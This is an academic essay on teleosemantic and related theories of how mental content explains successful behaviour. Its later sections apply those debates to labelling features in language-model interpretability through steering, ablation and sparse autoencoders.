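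Ludwig considers whether Dretske could repair his account by saying that learning recruits a state to play a flexible role, causing different movements depending on which other states are present. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could achieve this, because it responds only to what reaches the animal, such as food in its mouth, regardless of what the strengthened state indicates about the world further away. It is hard to see how such a process could give a state a role that depends on what that state and the animal's other states are about.

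This objection is not decisive. The jay's stomach also responds only to what reaches it, but the bird learned about butterflies because, in its surroundings, the sickness depended on them. Similarly, an animal that met the same danger in many different situations might come to use one internal state flexibly, because no fixed reaction would work in all of them. But Dretske's simple model of one state, one movement and one reward doesn't describe how this would happen.

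Entirely new behaviour raises a further problem. Suppose Ann is caught in the rain without an umbrella and, for the first time, holds a tea tray over her head. Her belief that it is raining helps to explain this, although nobody has ever rewarded her for doing it. Melnyk objected that Dretske's account can't be extended to novel behaviour. Dretske admitted that he had not extended it, but denied that doing so was impossible, and said that chapter 6 of *Explaining Behavior* was all about this.

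New behaviour helps Dretske in one way. Ann's belief had its content long before she picked up the tray, so the content does not come too late to explain what she did, whereas C's meaning came too late to explain the jay's first lesson. But the history that gave the belief its content concerned other acts, such as taking an umbrella. That history could explain her picking up the tray only if something from it were still affecting her behaviour, for example if her earlier learning had linked the belief to keeping water off in general, and not just to umbrellas. The history would then have a real role, but we would again have to ask whether the new act is explained by the content or only by the past indication that helped to fix it.

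In *Content, intention, and explanation*, Hilbert argues that even if Dretske can account for each act separately, he still has trouble with long sequences of acts. Some sequences are produced by what Hilbert calls chaining, which relies on a fit between the animal's internal structure and its environment. For example, a rat runs down a corridor, which brings it within sight of a lever, and seeing the lever makes it press. The rat needs no plan, because each step leads it to the cue for the next.

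Other sequences make sense only in relation to a goal. If Ann is going to Rome in June, she might buy a ticket in March and cancel her newspaper in May. Buying the ticket helps her get there, but cancelling the newspaper doesn't, and it would be pointless unless she expected to go.

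## Theories that define content by successful behaviour

According to *success semantics*, the content of a belief is the condition under which the actions it prompts succeed. Suppose Ann cancels her newspaper for June and asks a neighbour to water her plants. Both actions will be useful to her only if she is away then. If one belief prompts both, it is presumably the belief that she will be away. Dretske asked how a state came to cause a movement, whereas success semantics defines content by what has to be true for the movement to succeed.

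Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, traces the idea to F. P. Ramsey, who wrote in 1927 about a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so the chicken believes that they are poisonous. Ramsey did not apply this to beliefs that people put into words, but in 1990 J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs. For Whyte, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that an action caused by the belief and any given desire will fulfil that desire.

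Hardly anything guarantees that an action will succeed. Someone who wants a cookie, and correctly believes that there are cookies in the cupboard, will still fail if she is wrong about where the cupboard is. Defenders reply that each belief contributes to many actions, so we can solve for the contents of all her beliefs together, as we would with simultaneous equations. But even if all her beliefs are true, she will fail if the cupboard is locked and she has never thought about locks. Whyte answers that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay objects that people often try things that they think may not work, so they can act without this belief. We could instead define it as whatever extra belief would guarantee success if it were true, but then true beliefs guarantee success only by definition. Nanay keeps the theory only for states that directly guide an action.

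### Producers, consumers and alarm calls

Teleosemantics doesn't need a guarantee, because it defines content by what explains why past actions succeeded. Artiga illustrates Ruth Millikan's version with the white-browed scrubwren, a small bird that trills when a predator approaches. Other scrubwrens hear the trill and flee. Fleeing from nothing wastes time and energy, so in the past fleeing benefited the birds only when there was danger. The trill therefore means something like "there is danger around".

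On this theory, a representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which acts on it. If R is the representation and F is what it represents, Artiga's definition is that R has the content F if and only if:

(a) R stands between a producer and a consumer that use a range of such states to cooperate, and we can describe this without mentioning content.

(b) The producer has the function of producing R when F obtains.

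(c) F is the success condition, specific to R, of the consumer's behaviour in response to R. That is, F explains why that behaviour succeeded in the evolutionary past.

The producer and the consumer can be parts of one animal. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* suggests that a monkey's visual system produces states that its motor system consumes, and that these states get their content the same way calls do. Success can also be more specific than survival. The job of thirst is to get water into the body, even if the water does the animal no good. A belief that guides a thirsty monkey's journey therefore represents whatever would make that journey end in a drink.

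This theory handles unreliable signals better than Dretske's does. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that usually give their eagle call at clouds and aeroplanes. The call still means "eagle", because looking up has helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle. Similarly, a few viceroys living near the jay, or some monarchs that had stored no poison, wouldn't change what the jay's state represents, because turning away helped the bird only when the butterfly was bitter.

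The theory also does not have to count every success as a sign of truth. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off towards a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief that the stream has water has not fulfilled its own function, which was to match the monkey's behaviour to water there.

### The objection from success

Suppose that a scrubwren hears the trill, dives into a bush and escapes from a hawk. It seems right to say that the dive paid off because the call was true. Peter Godfrey-Smith, who described truth as a "fuel for success", argued in 1996 that theories like Millikan's have difficulty saying this. Shea developed the objection in 2007. Artiga sets it out as an argument against the standard version of teleosemantics:

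1. On this theory, successful behaviour explains what it is to have a true belief.
2. If successful behaviour explains true belief, then true belief cannot explain successful behaviour.
3. So, on this theory, true belief cannot explain successful behaviour.
4. But true beliefs do help to explain the success of the behaviour they cause.
5. So the theory is false.

The argument concerns the success of behaviour, not behaviour itself. The scrubwren dived because it heard the call, and it would have dived the same way if the call had been false. Baker and Ludwig ask whether meaning can explain why C makes the jay turn away, whereas Godfrey-Smith and Shea ask whether truth can explain why a response like that succeeds. A theory might answer one of these questions well and the other badly.

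Shea compares the teleosemantic explanation to opium's dormitive virtue. He accepts that "the call was true" is informative, since it rules out the possibility that the dive succeeded by luck or because of what another animal did. But he thinks the explanation is thin, because it groups this dive with earlier successful dives without explaining why acting on a true call leads to success.

Some philosophers would reject step 4 and accept that truth explains nothing. Artiga thinks this would be odd for theorists who have worked so hard to explain content, and would look like a way to escape the objection. Still, step 4 may not hold for every representation. Nanay argues elsewhere that natural selection favours correctness in representations that directly bring about and guide action, but not in all others. The state that an alarm call produces in a listening bird guides action, so the scrubwren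 is a fair test.

### Infotel-semantics

Shea's remedy was to add a condition about what the representation correlates with. He called the result *infotel-semantics*, because it combines information with teleosemantics. The kind of information he had in mind is much weaker than Dretske's indication. As Artiga reports the definition, R carries *correlational information* about F when, for a common natural reason within some region and period,

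P(F | R) > P(F | not R)

R then has the content F if four conditions hold:

(a) R belongs to a range of representations that a producer and a consumer use to cooperate, and every representation in the range also meets conditions (b) to (d).

(b) R carries correlational information about F.

(c) The evolutionary explanation of why the system exists today mentions that such representations carried information about F.

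(d) F is the evolutionary success condition, specific to R, of what the consumer does in response to R.

Suppose we watch a group of scrubwrens on 1,000 occasions. A predator is near on 50 of those occasions. On another 120, there is no predator, but a harmless bird flies low overhead, and the scrubwrens sometimes mistake it for a hawk.

| | Call | No call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator near | 40 | 10 | 50 |
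| Harmless bird overhead | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Neither | 0 | 830 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The probability of a predator is 40/100, or 0.40, when there is a call, and 10/900, or about 0.01, when there isn't. The call therefore carries correlational information about predators, although most calls are false alarms. The call would not indicate predators by Dretske's strict standard.

The call also carries information about harmless birds. The probability that one is present is 0.60 when there is a call and about 0.07 when there isn't. Condition (d) prevents the call from meaning "harmless bird", because fleeing from a harmless bird has never benefited a scrubwren.

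This seems to supply what Godfrey-Smith asked for, a part of content that is distinct from success. We could fill in the whole table without knowing how any listening bird responded or whether it survived. The table also helps explain why responding to the call is a good habit. A predator would be nearby on 5 per cent of a scrubwren's dives if it dived at random, but is nearby on 40 per cent if it dives when it hears the call.

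Artiga doubts that such a weak relation can explain success. His example is the firefly *Photinus*, whose females flash to attract males. Females of another species, *Photuris versicolor*, copy the flashes and eat the males that come. When a male *Photinus* sees the signal, his brain state raises the probability that a willing mate is present, but also the probability that a predator is. Since this state carries information both about what would make the male's approach succeed and about what would make it fail, Artiga thinks that carrying information can't explain success.

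He adds that false signals carry the same information as true ones. In the invented case, 40 calls are true and 60 are false, and all 100 raise the probability of a predator by the same amount. So the information can't distinguish the useful dives from the wasted ones. Shea could say that only true calls carry information, but then, as with Dretske's indication, no call could be false.

Artiga is right about individual dives. A predator's presence made the difference on the 40 occasions, and the information only makes a predator's presence likely. But the correlation between calls and predators explains much of why diving at calls succeeds as often as it does. If scrubwrens called at random, their calls could still be true now and then, and a dive at a true call would still succeed, but the habit of diving would be much less useful.

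### Past success, several conditions and new signals

Artiga also argues that the standard theory never needed the extra condition. One of his reasons is that the call got its content from past successes, which don't include today's dive. He compares this with the difference between a trait that is adaptive and one that is an adaptation. A trait is adaptive if it helps an animal in its present surroundings, so saying that an animal is doing well there because its traits are adaptive explains little. A trait is an adaptation if selection produced it in the past, whatever it does now. Elephants' tusks are probably adaptations, but they are no longer adaptive, because poachers kill elephants for the ivory.

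This removes the circularity, but it doesn't answer Shea's complaint that the explanation is thin. Ancestral scrubwrens may also pose a problem, because their successes helped to give the call its content. Artiga answers that a call's content at any time depends on what happened before that time. This works for every generation except the earliest. The first trills that saved a bird had no history of success, so they had no content, and their truth can't explain why they helped. Dretske's account faced the same difficulty with the jay's first lesson.

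Artiga's next reason is that standard teleosemantics defines content by several conditions. There must be a producer and a consumer, both must have functions, and they must have evolved to cooperate. As with Ann's belief about the rain, a state defined by many conditions can explain one of its effects without triviality. Shea uses this argument for his own theory, and Artiga says that standard teleosemantics can use it equally well.

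These conditions help less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it one content and not another. Condition (a) bears mainly on the first question. Condition (b) mentions F, but the producer has the function of calling when F obtains only because the consumer's response succeeds when F obtains. If we delete everything about the success of fleeing, we can still tell that the trill is a signal, but not that it means danger. Shea's correlation, by contrast, would remain, and would narrow the possible contents to things like hawks and harmless birds.

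Artiga's remaining reason concerns new signals. The angle of a honeybee's dance shows the direction of food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles shows how far away the food is. A bee might perform a dance that no bee has performed before, perhaps for nectar 235 metres away in a certain direction. No bee has responded to this dance before, so it can't get its content from past responses to it. Teleosemanticists say that evolution selected a rule for matching dances with places, and that the rule gives the new dance its content.

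When we call the new dance true, we can't just mean that it belongs with earlier dances that had the same content, because there weren't any. Shea could reply that it still belongs with earlier dances that followed the same rule. But this reply concedes something, because we can work out which field the other bees will fly to from the rule, but not from the fact that dances like this have worked before. Of Artiga's three reasons, this one best supports the claim that the explanation is not thin. It applies more easily to bees than to scrubwrens, although Artiga, following Millikan, thinks that almost every signal is new in a small way, because an alarm call, for example, means that there is danger *now*.

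New signals also cause trouble for infotel-semantics. Suppose a bee performs a new dance, and there is no nectar at the corresponding place. This dance has never correlated with nectar there, so on Shea's conditions it has no content, although it looks like an ordinary mistake. Shea could ask instead whether angles and numbers of waggles correlate with directions and distances across all dances. He would then have to give up the requirement that every representation in the range meet condition (b).

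### What the truth of a call adds

The argument so far has been about how the call gets its content, but step 1 mentions *true* belief. Artiga points out that teleosemantics doesn't define truth by success. Its defenders usually say that a representation is true if and only if what it represents is the case. Past success helps to determine that the trill means danger, but whether today's trill is true depends only on whether there is danger today.

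To see what this does for the explanation, we can put the definition in place of the word "true", as Ludwig did with Dretske's "represents". The claim that the dive paid off because the call was true becomes:

The dive paid off because there was danger, and danger is what made fleeing from such calls succeed in the past.

This isn't circular. A hawk can be near whether or not any bird dives, so the danger is distinct from the success it helps explain, and step 2 fails. But the hawk's presence seems to explain the success by itself, and the history of the call seems to add very little. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* makes a related criticism of theories that explain truth by causal connections between beliefs and the world. On those theories, truth depends partly on a belief's history, but whether an action succeeds depends on the belief's present causal powers. The paper concludes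 that such theories explain success no better than deflationary theories, which deny that truth is a substantial property. A deflationist would say that calling the trill true adds hardly anything to saying there is danger.

The history does have one use, which is to pick out the relevant fact about that moment from the many others. Someone who had never seen a scrubwren could learn from it that the hawk mattered, and that the day of the week and the flowering bush did not. With bees, we can also use the word "true" to generalise. "Bees that follow true dances find nectar" covers thousands of dances and places that we could not list one by one.

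In her 2007 reply to Shea, Millikan argued that we can explain why behaviour succeeds by the truth of the representations behind it, without mentioning natural information. She did think that information matters for the input to simple representational systems, but she preferred her own notion of "locally recurrent natural information" to Shea's correlational kind. According to Artiga, she agreed that citing a true representation rules out other causes of success, but denied that the explanation is as thin as Shea had said. Artiga thinks it would be hard to settle how thin an acceptable explanation can be.

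Shea and Millikan may disagree less than this suggests. Both expect calls to correlate with danger in practice, but they disagree about whether the correlation helps give the call its content or only helps explain how producers manage to do their job.

### How content explains

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replaced infotel-semantics with a broader theory that no longer requires a consumer and covers learning as well as evolution. On this theory, content depends on what a system has the function of achieving, the internal steps by which it achieves this, and the relations between those steps and the world.

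In one of his examples, a monkey has to choose between two buckets and gets a reward for picking the one with more objects. For each bucket, a separate group of cells in the monkey's brain becomes more active as the number of objects goes up, and the monkey reaches for the bucket whose group is more active. Suppose one bucket has nine objects and the other six. The monkey succeeds because one state correlates with the nine, another with the six, and a further process compares them. If the first state misrepresents the nine objects as five, the monkey will pick the wrong bucket. Truth and error now explain the monkey's success and failure by showing how it does the task, which pointing to its past success would not do.

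Shea says that standard teleosemantics mostly sorts representations by the behaviour they produce, while his theory explains how the behaviour comes about. He admits that his theory has only a slight advantage in prediction. A defender of the standard theory can add the empirical observation that representations usually correlate with what they represent. The two theories then make different predictions only in unusual cases, such as when the producer generates signals at random.

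Not every useful mechanism has content on this view. When someone fires a rifle, a finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, and the pin sets off the cartridge. Saying that the moving pin represents that the finger has pulled the trigger would only rename the steps of a mechanical explanation that was already complete. By contrast, many different sights and sounds can put the monkey's brain into the state for "nine", and the monkey can get hold of the bucket by many different movements. An explanation that listed every pattern of light and every muscle would miss what these cases have in common, which is a number of objects at one end and a bucket at the other. Shea calls this *bridging*. He concludes that Dretske's magnetic bacteria don't represent anything, because they can't produce the outcome, swimming towards oxygen-free water, in response to a range of different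 inputs.

Souza Filho, in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, defends a similar pair of requirements. He holds that the distinctive role of representations is to explain success, because a list of causes inside an animal doesn't include any result that the animal is pursuing. But he thinks that this requirement alone would attribute representations to far too many things, such as single-celled paramecia, which swim away from light and have depended on doing so to survive. So he also requires a mechanism that keeps the internal state the same when the same thing stimulates the animal in different ways.

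Shea compares content to the shape of a square peg that won't go into a round hole of the same area. Some philosophers say that the squareness explains why the peg won't fit, while other physical properties of the wood stop it from fitting. Shea claims only that content is relevant to behaviour in at least this way, and leaves open whether it also causes behaviour. This won't satisfy anyone who, like Dretske, requires meaning to make a causal difference.

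Shea's theory appeals partly to a system's history and partly to what the system is like now. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, argues that it is hard to establish how the two are supposed to complement each other. This objection has some merit. In the bucket example, the correlations and the comparison seem to explain the monkey's success today, and the history of rewards seems to explain only why getting the fuller bucket counts as success.

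### Is content only a convenient label?

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts most of Shea's explanation but doesn't think it needs content. We can say that a state of the monkey's brain correlates with nine objects, that it takes part in a comparison, and that the comparison leads to a reward. Egan calls the further claim that the state *represents* nine objects a "gloss", a convenient shorthand for such facts. She doesn't think bridging requires content either, because we can group the different sights and sounds by the brain state they all cause.

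Shea anticipated part of this. He thinks that anyone who agrees that these facts occur together, and that they explain success and failure, has accepted everything Shea means by content and is arguing only about a word. Egan denies that the disagreement is verbal. If she is right, the circularity objection loses its force because step 4 is false as stated. The correlation and the internal process would explain success, and "true" would only be shorthand for them.

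Egan also argues that Shea can't say exactly what a state represents without relying on theorists' preferences. The state that makes a frog snap correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. Shea chooses the last of these because that correlation directly explains how frogs fed themselves. The correlation with small dark things explains it only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. Egan replies that all three correlations are equally real, and that choosing the shorter explanation reflects our preferences rather than a fact about frogs.

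But there does seem to be a difference in the world between the contents "food" and "small dark thing". A frog that caught small dark things with no food in them would starve, while a frog whose state responded to pale food would eat well. The frog's ancestors survived because what they caught was nourishing, not because it was dark, and this would be true even if nobody ever explained anything. The same test doesn't help us choose between "food" and "protein", and Egan may be right about choices that fine. Bergman (2024) suggests that teleosemantics is compatible with some indeterminacy of this sort. Scrubwrens can certainly flee effectively even if there is no fact about whether their call means "danger" or "predator".

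### Wormlike things and prey

Karen Neander's theory, which she set out in full in 2017, avoids defining content by the success of behaviour. Collier (2018) explains in *Seeing Past Causes* that, on this theory, a simple perceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. In a toad's brain, certain cells fire when something long and thin moves through its field of view, and the toad then snaps at it. Neander says that these cells represent something wormlike because they have the function of responding to wormlike things. Evolution is still part of the theory, since the cells got this function from the fact that responding to wormlike things helped the toad's ancestors. But we find out what the cells represent by looking at what makes them fire, not at what makes snapping beneficial.

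This gives the content the kind of independence that Godfrey-Smith wanted, since whether something wormlike is in front of the toad does not depend on whether the toad gets a meal. But it also means that a true representation need not lead to success, even if the toad does everything right. For example, when a toad snaps at the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, it correctly represents something wormlike but gets a distasteful mouthful. To explain why snapping usually works, we have to add that most wormlike things are prey, which is not part of what the cells represent.

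Godfrey-Smith worried that a theory could tie content so closely to success that content could not explain success. The toad example shows that a theory can also tie them too loosely. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* goes further and argues that content can explain success only on a theory that links the two by definition.

Collier would give the toad's cells two contents, "wormlike" and "prey". He holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of occurring together with, and that these cells have the function of occurring together with both. "Wormlike" explains how the toad's visual system works, including its response to red earthworms. "Prey" explains why it is appropriate for the toad to snap. Neander considers it an advantage of her theory that it gives the cells only one content, but Collier thinks one content can't provide both explanations. On his view,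 a toad that snaps at a red earthworm is right about its shape but wrong about its being prey, and that error explains why the snap was a failure.

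## Labelling neural features by the effects of changing them

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can look at a state's causes or at its effects, the same choice that divides Neander from Millikan. They have an advantage over researchers who study toads, because they can read and change any number inside a network.

A *language model* is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The main list, which each layer reads and adds to, is the *residual stream*. If we treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, some directions in that space seem to correspond to particular subjects. A *feature* is a unit, direction or subspace that researchers treat as one meaningful component. Its *label* is the words they attach to it, such as "mentions of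 coffee".

Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes one that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used in 2024. It had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that unit, Claude kept writing about the bridge.

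Chalmers connects this kind of evidence with theories of content. On an *information* principle, a state represents what it correlates with, so a unit that fires in response to cats probably represents cats. On a *use* principle, a state represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards, so if amplifying the unit makes the system write about cats, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough. Information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several contents equally possible.

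### Ablation, patching and steering

To label a feature from its inputs, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages where the feature is most active, and looks for what they have in common. Since there may be millions of features, a second language model usually reads the passages and writes the label.

To label a feature by its effects on the model's output, a researcher has to change the feature's value. *Ablation* sets it to zero. If this makes the model less likely to continue "Espresso contains" with "caffeine", the feature was helping to produce that word.

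*Patching* replaces the value of a feature, or of a whole set of activations, with the value it had on another input. Chalmers describes an experiment in which a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations at particular places. Apart from the last layer, restoring a middle layer did most to bring "Paris" back. When researchers altered that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which is odd if the change had given it a belief about where the tower is.

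*Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

a becomes a + αd

Here a is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Some researchers instead *clamp* the feature, holding it at a chosen value whatever the input.

### An output-based procedure, step by step

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, label features by a method they call TokenChange:

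1. Run 32 random prompts, each 32 tokens long, through the model. At every position, record the score that the model gives to each token it might write next.
2. Clamp the feature to a high value and record the scores again.
3. For each token in the model's vocabulary, average the change in score over all positions and prompts.
4. Give a second language model the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most, and ask it to describe the feature.

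If z is a token's score before clamping and z′ its score afterwards, step 3 computes

Δ(token) = (1/N) Σ [z′(token) − z(token)]

where N is 32 × 32, or 1,024 positions. If "coffee", "espresso" and "latte" come out on top, the label will probably mention coffee.

The other output-based method, VocabProj, uses less compute and involves no intervention. It multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, then lists the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

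Gur-Arieh and colleagues then test each label in two ways. In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four different strengths, which gives 12 short texts. The researchers also produce 12 texts for each of two random features. Another language model, the judge, gets the label and all three sets of texts and has to pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In the input test, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature is more active, on average, for the first five.

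The input test is the more demanding of the two for a label that came from TokenChange. The output test uses new prompts but checks for the same kind of effect that suggested the label. The input test checks which sentences activate the feature, information that the four steps above did not use.

### Is the coffee label circular?

Suppose a researcher amplifies a feature, the model writes about coffee, and she labels the feature "coffee". Someone then asks her why the model wrote about coffee, and she answers that she amplified the coffee feature.

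This isn't a definitional circle, because we understand the ordinary word "coffee" without knowing anything about the network. It isn't an explanatory circle either, because the text is her evidence for the label but didn't cause the feature. Evidence and explanation often run in opposite directions like this, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash and then explains the rash by the measles.

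The problem with her explanation is how little it explains. If all she knows about the coffee feature is that amplifying it produces coffee talk, she has said only that the model wrote about coffee because she amplified something that makes it write about coffee. Like the claim that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, this is still slightly informative, because it traces the text to one direction out of a great many and rules out the prompt as the whole cause. The doctor's diagnosis of measles explains much more, because measles also produces a fever and spreads to the patient's sister.

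The label can also become an untestable interpretation. If the model writes about tea, the researcher can change the label to "hot drinks". If it writes nonsense, she can say that α was too large, and if nothing changes, that α was too small. Any of these may be correct. The problem is adjusting the label, the strength and the prompts until they agree, and then presenting the agreement as evidence.

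### Three features that produce coffee talk

An invented example shows what would make the label more substantial. A researcher has three features, each of which makes the network talk about coffee when she amplifies it. The *subject feature* tracks coffee. The *spelling feature* tracks the letters "coff". The *idle feature* is a direction that the network never uses on ordinary text, but adding it changes the output. The researcher doesn't know which feature is which.

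| Test | Subject feature | Spelling feature | Idle feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on the 20 prompts used to choose the label: outputs about coffee | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Steering on 50 new prompts about funerals: outputs about coffee | 40 | 7 | 41 |
| 100 passages about espresso without the word "coffee": feature active | 85 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 passages about coffins: feature active | 2 | 94 | 0 |
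| Probability of "caffeine" after "Espresso contains", before and after ablation | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.60, 0.60 |

She can't tell the features apart using the prompts she started with. The funeral prompts reveal the spelling feature, because amplifying it there mostly makes the network mention coffins. The idle feature passes both steering tests, and could still pass if she added hundreds of new prompts. To detect it, she has to observe the network without intervening, or ablate the feature and find that nothing changes because it was already at zero.

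The subject feature's label now explains something. She chose "coffee" because of what the model wrote under steering, but from that label she also expected activity in the espresso passages and a fall in the probability of "caffeine". We asked whether Ann's belief would still be the same state if we deleted the clause about umbrellas. If we delete everything about steering here, the remaining evidence still favours "coffee".

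The figure of 85 in 100 flatters the feature, though. Suppose that one passage in 100 of ordinary text is about coffee, and that the feature is also active in 2 per cent of all other passages. Among 10,000 passages, it will be active in 85 of the 100 about coffee and 198 of the 9,900 about other things:

P(coffee | feature active) = 85 / (85 + 198) ≈ 0.30

If she had tested the feature on 100 coffee passages and 100 others, she would have got 85/87, or about 0.98. The feature still carries information about coffee, since the probability that a passage is about coffee is below 0.002 when the feature is inactive. But when it is active, the text is usually about something else, so "the coffee feature was active" would often be a poor explanation of what the model wrote.

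### The feature that was active for coffins

The spelling feature has a real counterpart. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model using published sparse autoencoders for all 32 of its layers. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 features, which were labelled by an automated process based only on inputs. The paper adopts a stricter definition by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and changing it changes the concept's role in the output.

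One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fit its label well in both what activated it and what steering it did. It was active for coffee passages in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With a steering coefficient of 2, it wrote "coffee". A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a breakfast drink grown in Brazil.

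A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was also active for "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, but when the feature was steered with a coefficient of −20, the model used words such as "casket" instead. The feature seems to track the token "coff". Another feature, labelled as about Morocco, was also active for "morsel" and "morals".

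This mistake came from labelling by input, and steering helped to expose it. But steering would probably have supported the wrong label if the researchers had tried only prompts about drinks. It helped because they found a sentence for which "coffee" and "coff" predicted different results. Whether the feature's response to "coffin" is an error is a separate question that depends on what the feature is supposed to do.

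Other results are harder to interpret. Steering with a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature labelled "references to the effects of coffee on health" produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8. Amplifying a pigeon feature made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every reported coefficient. In each case, we could attribute the result to the label or to the coefficient, and without a rule fixed beforehand it would be easy to choose whichever explanation let us keep the hypothesis.

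Labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. Layer 18 has five features whose labels concern coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. The feature with the matching label had the highest score in only two of the five groups. Three features in different layers share the exact label "references to coffee" but behave differently. Ronge and colleagues looked for revealing examples and did not have the resources for a representative sample, so we can't tell from their study how common such failures are.

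### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a better idea of the scale of the problem, because they sampled about 12,000 features from four models. Input-based labels generally did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, often by a wide margin. For single units in one version of Llama 3.1, input-based labels passed the input test 86 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for TokenChange, an output-based method. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, input-based labels passed the output test 49 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for TokenChange and 33 per cent for guessing. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

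A feature can detect one thing and promote another, so two different labels for it can both be correct. One feature was active mainly for sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made the model write about war. These two findings suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Collier gave the toad's cells two contents for a similar reason.

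The researchers also compared input-based labels with VocabProj labels by hand for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features, and for another 46 per cent one label was broader or the two described complementary aspects. For the remaining 13 per cent, the labels had no clear relation, although the researchers considered only labels that had passed both tests. If two unrelated labels can both pass, passing is weak evidence for either.

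Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two earlier studies that found signs of the same gap. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that neurons with input-based labels lacked causal influence on the concepts in those labels. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with an intervention-based score.

Output-based labels can nevertheless predict something about inputs. Some features are "dead", meaning that no text in a large sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based descriptions and top tokens of 1,850 dead features to construct prompts that might activate them. They succeeded with 62 per cent of those in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in another part of the network. This is impressive, because an ordinary search had missed these inputs. However, they tried about 1,600 prompts for each feature and counted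 the feature as a success if any one of them worked. In 73 per cent of the successful cases, a prompt of a start marker and one sampled token was enough, while sentences written to fit the label worked in only 12 per cent. So the results mostly show that the features respond to certain tokens, and are weaker evidence that they respond to concepts.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) base the labels themselves on steering. They studied how Gemma 3 represents its default character, the Assistant, and how this differs from playing a role or telling a story. For each feature, they steered the model on 12 prompts, with α at 2 and −2 and three samples each, producing 72 texts. A language model then compared these with 36 unsteered texts, described the most coherent change and marked the texts that showed it. They kept a feature only if the change appeared in at least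 10 of the 12 texts in two or more of six groups, and then labelled it by hand.

They checked the judge against human annotators, which helps show that it described the texts correctly. But the same texts both suggested and confirmed each label. Danilov and colleagues went further with four features that made the Assistant interrupt a role or a story with its own commentary. They steered these features in longer conversations, after the model had already begun to play a character. This test could have counted against the label, but three of the four features still brought the Assistant back.

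They also measured natural activation on 42,500 samples. In layer 9, features that brought out the Assistant under steering had 26 per cent of their average activation in ordinary Assistant replies and 27 per cent in stories. In layer 22, the figures were 47 and 0 per cent, although only two such features remained. So natural activation supports the label in layer 22, but in layer 9 the effect of amplifying these features is a poor guide to when they activate naturally.

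High scores for input-based labels also need a baseline for comparison. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that automated labels can score highly even in random networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing but still turns different words into different activations. A feature might therefore be active for only a few words, and a label that listed them would predict its activity well. A high score shows that a label fits the feature's activity, but not that training produced that activity or that the network uses it.

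Researchers can at least measure how a random feature would score. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use random directions as a baseline for their study of individual neurons. They also test their descriptions in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activity and constructing new inputs for it.

### Why control doesn't show that a network encodes a concept

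Joshi and colleagues sort questions about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things go together, and those on the middle rung are about whether changing one thing changes another. Questions on the top rung are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

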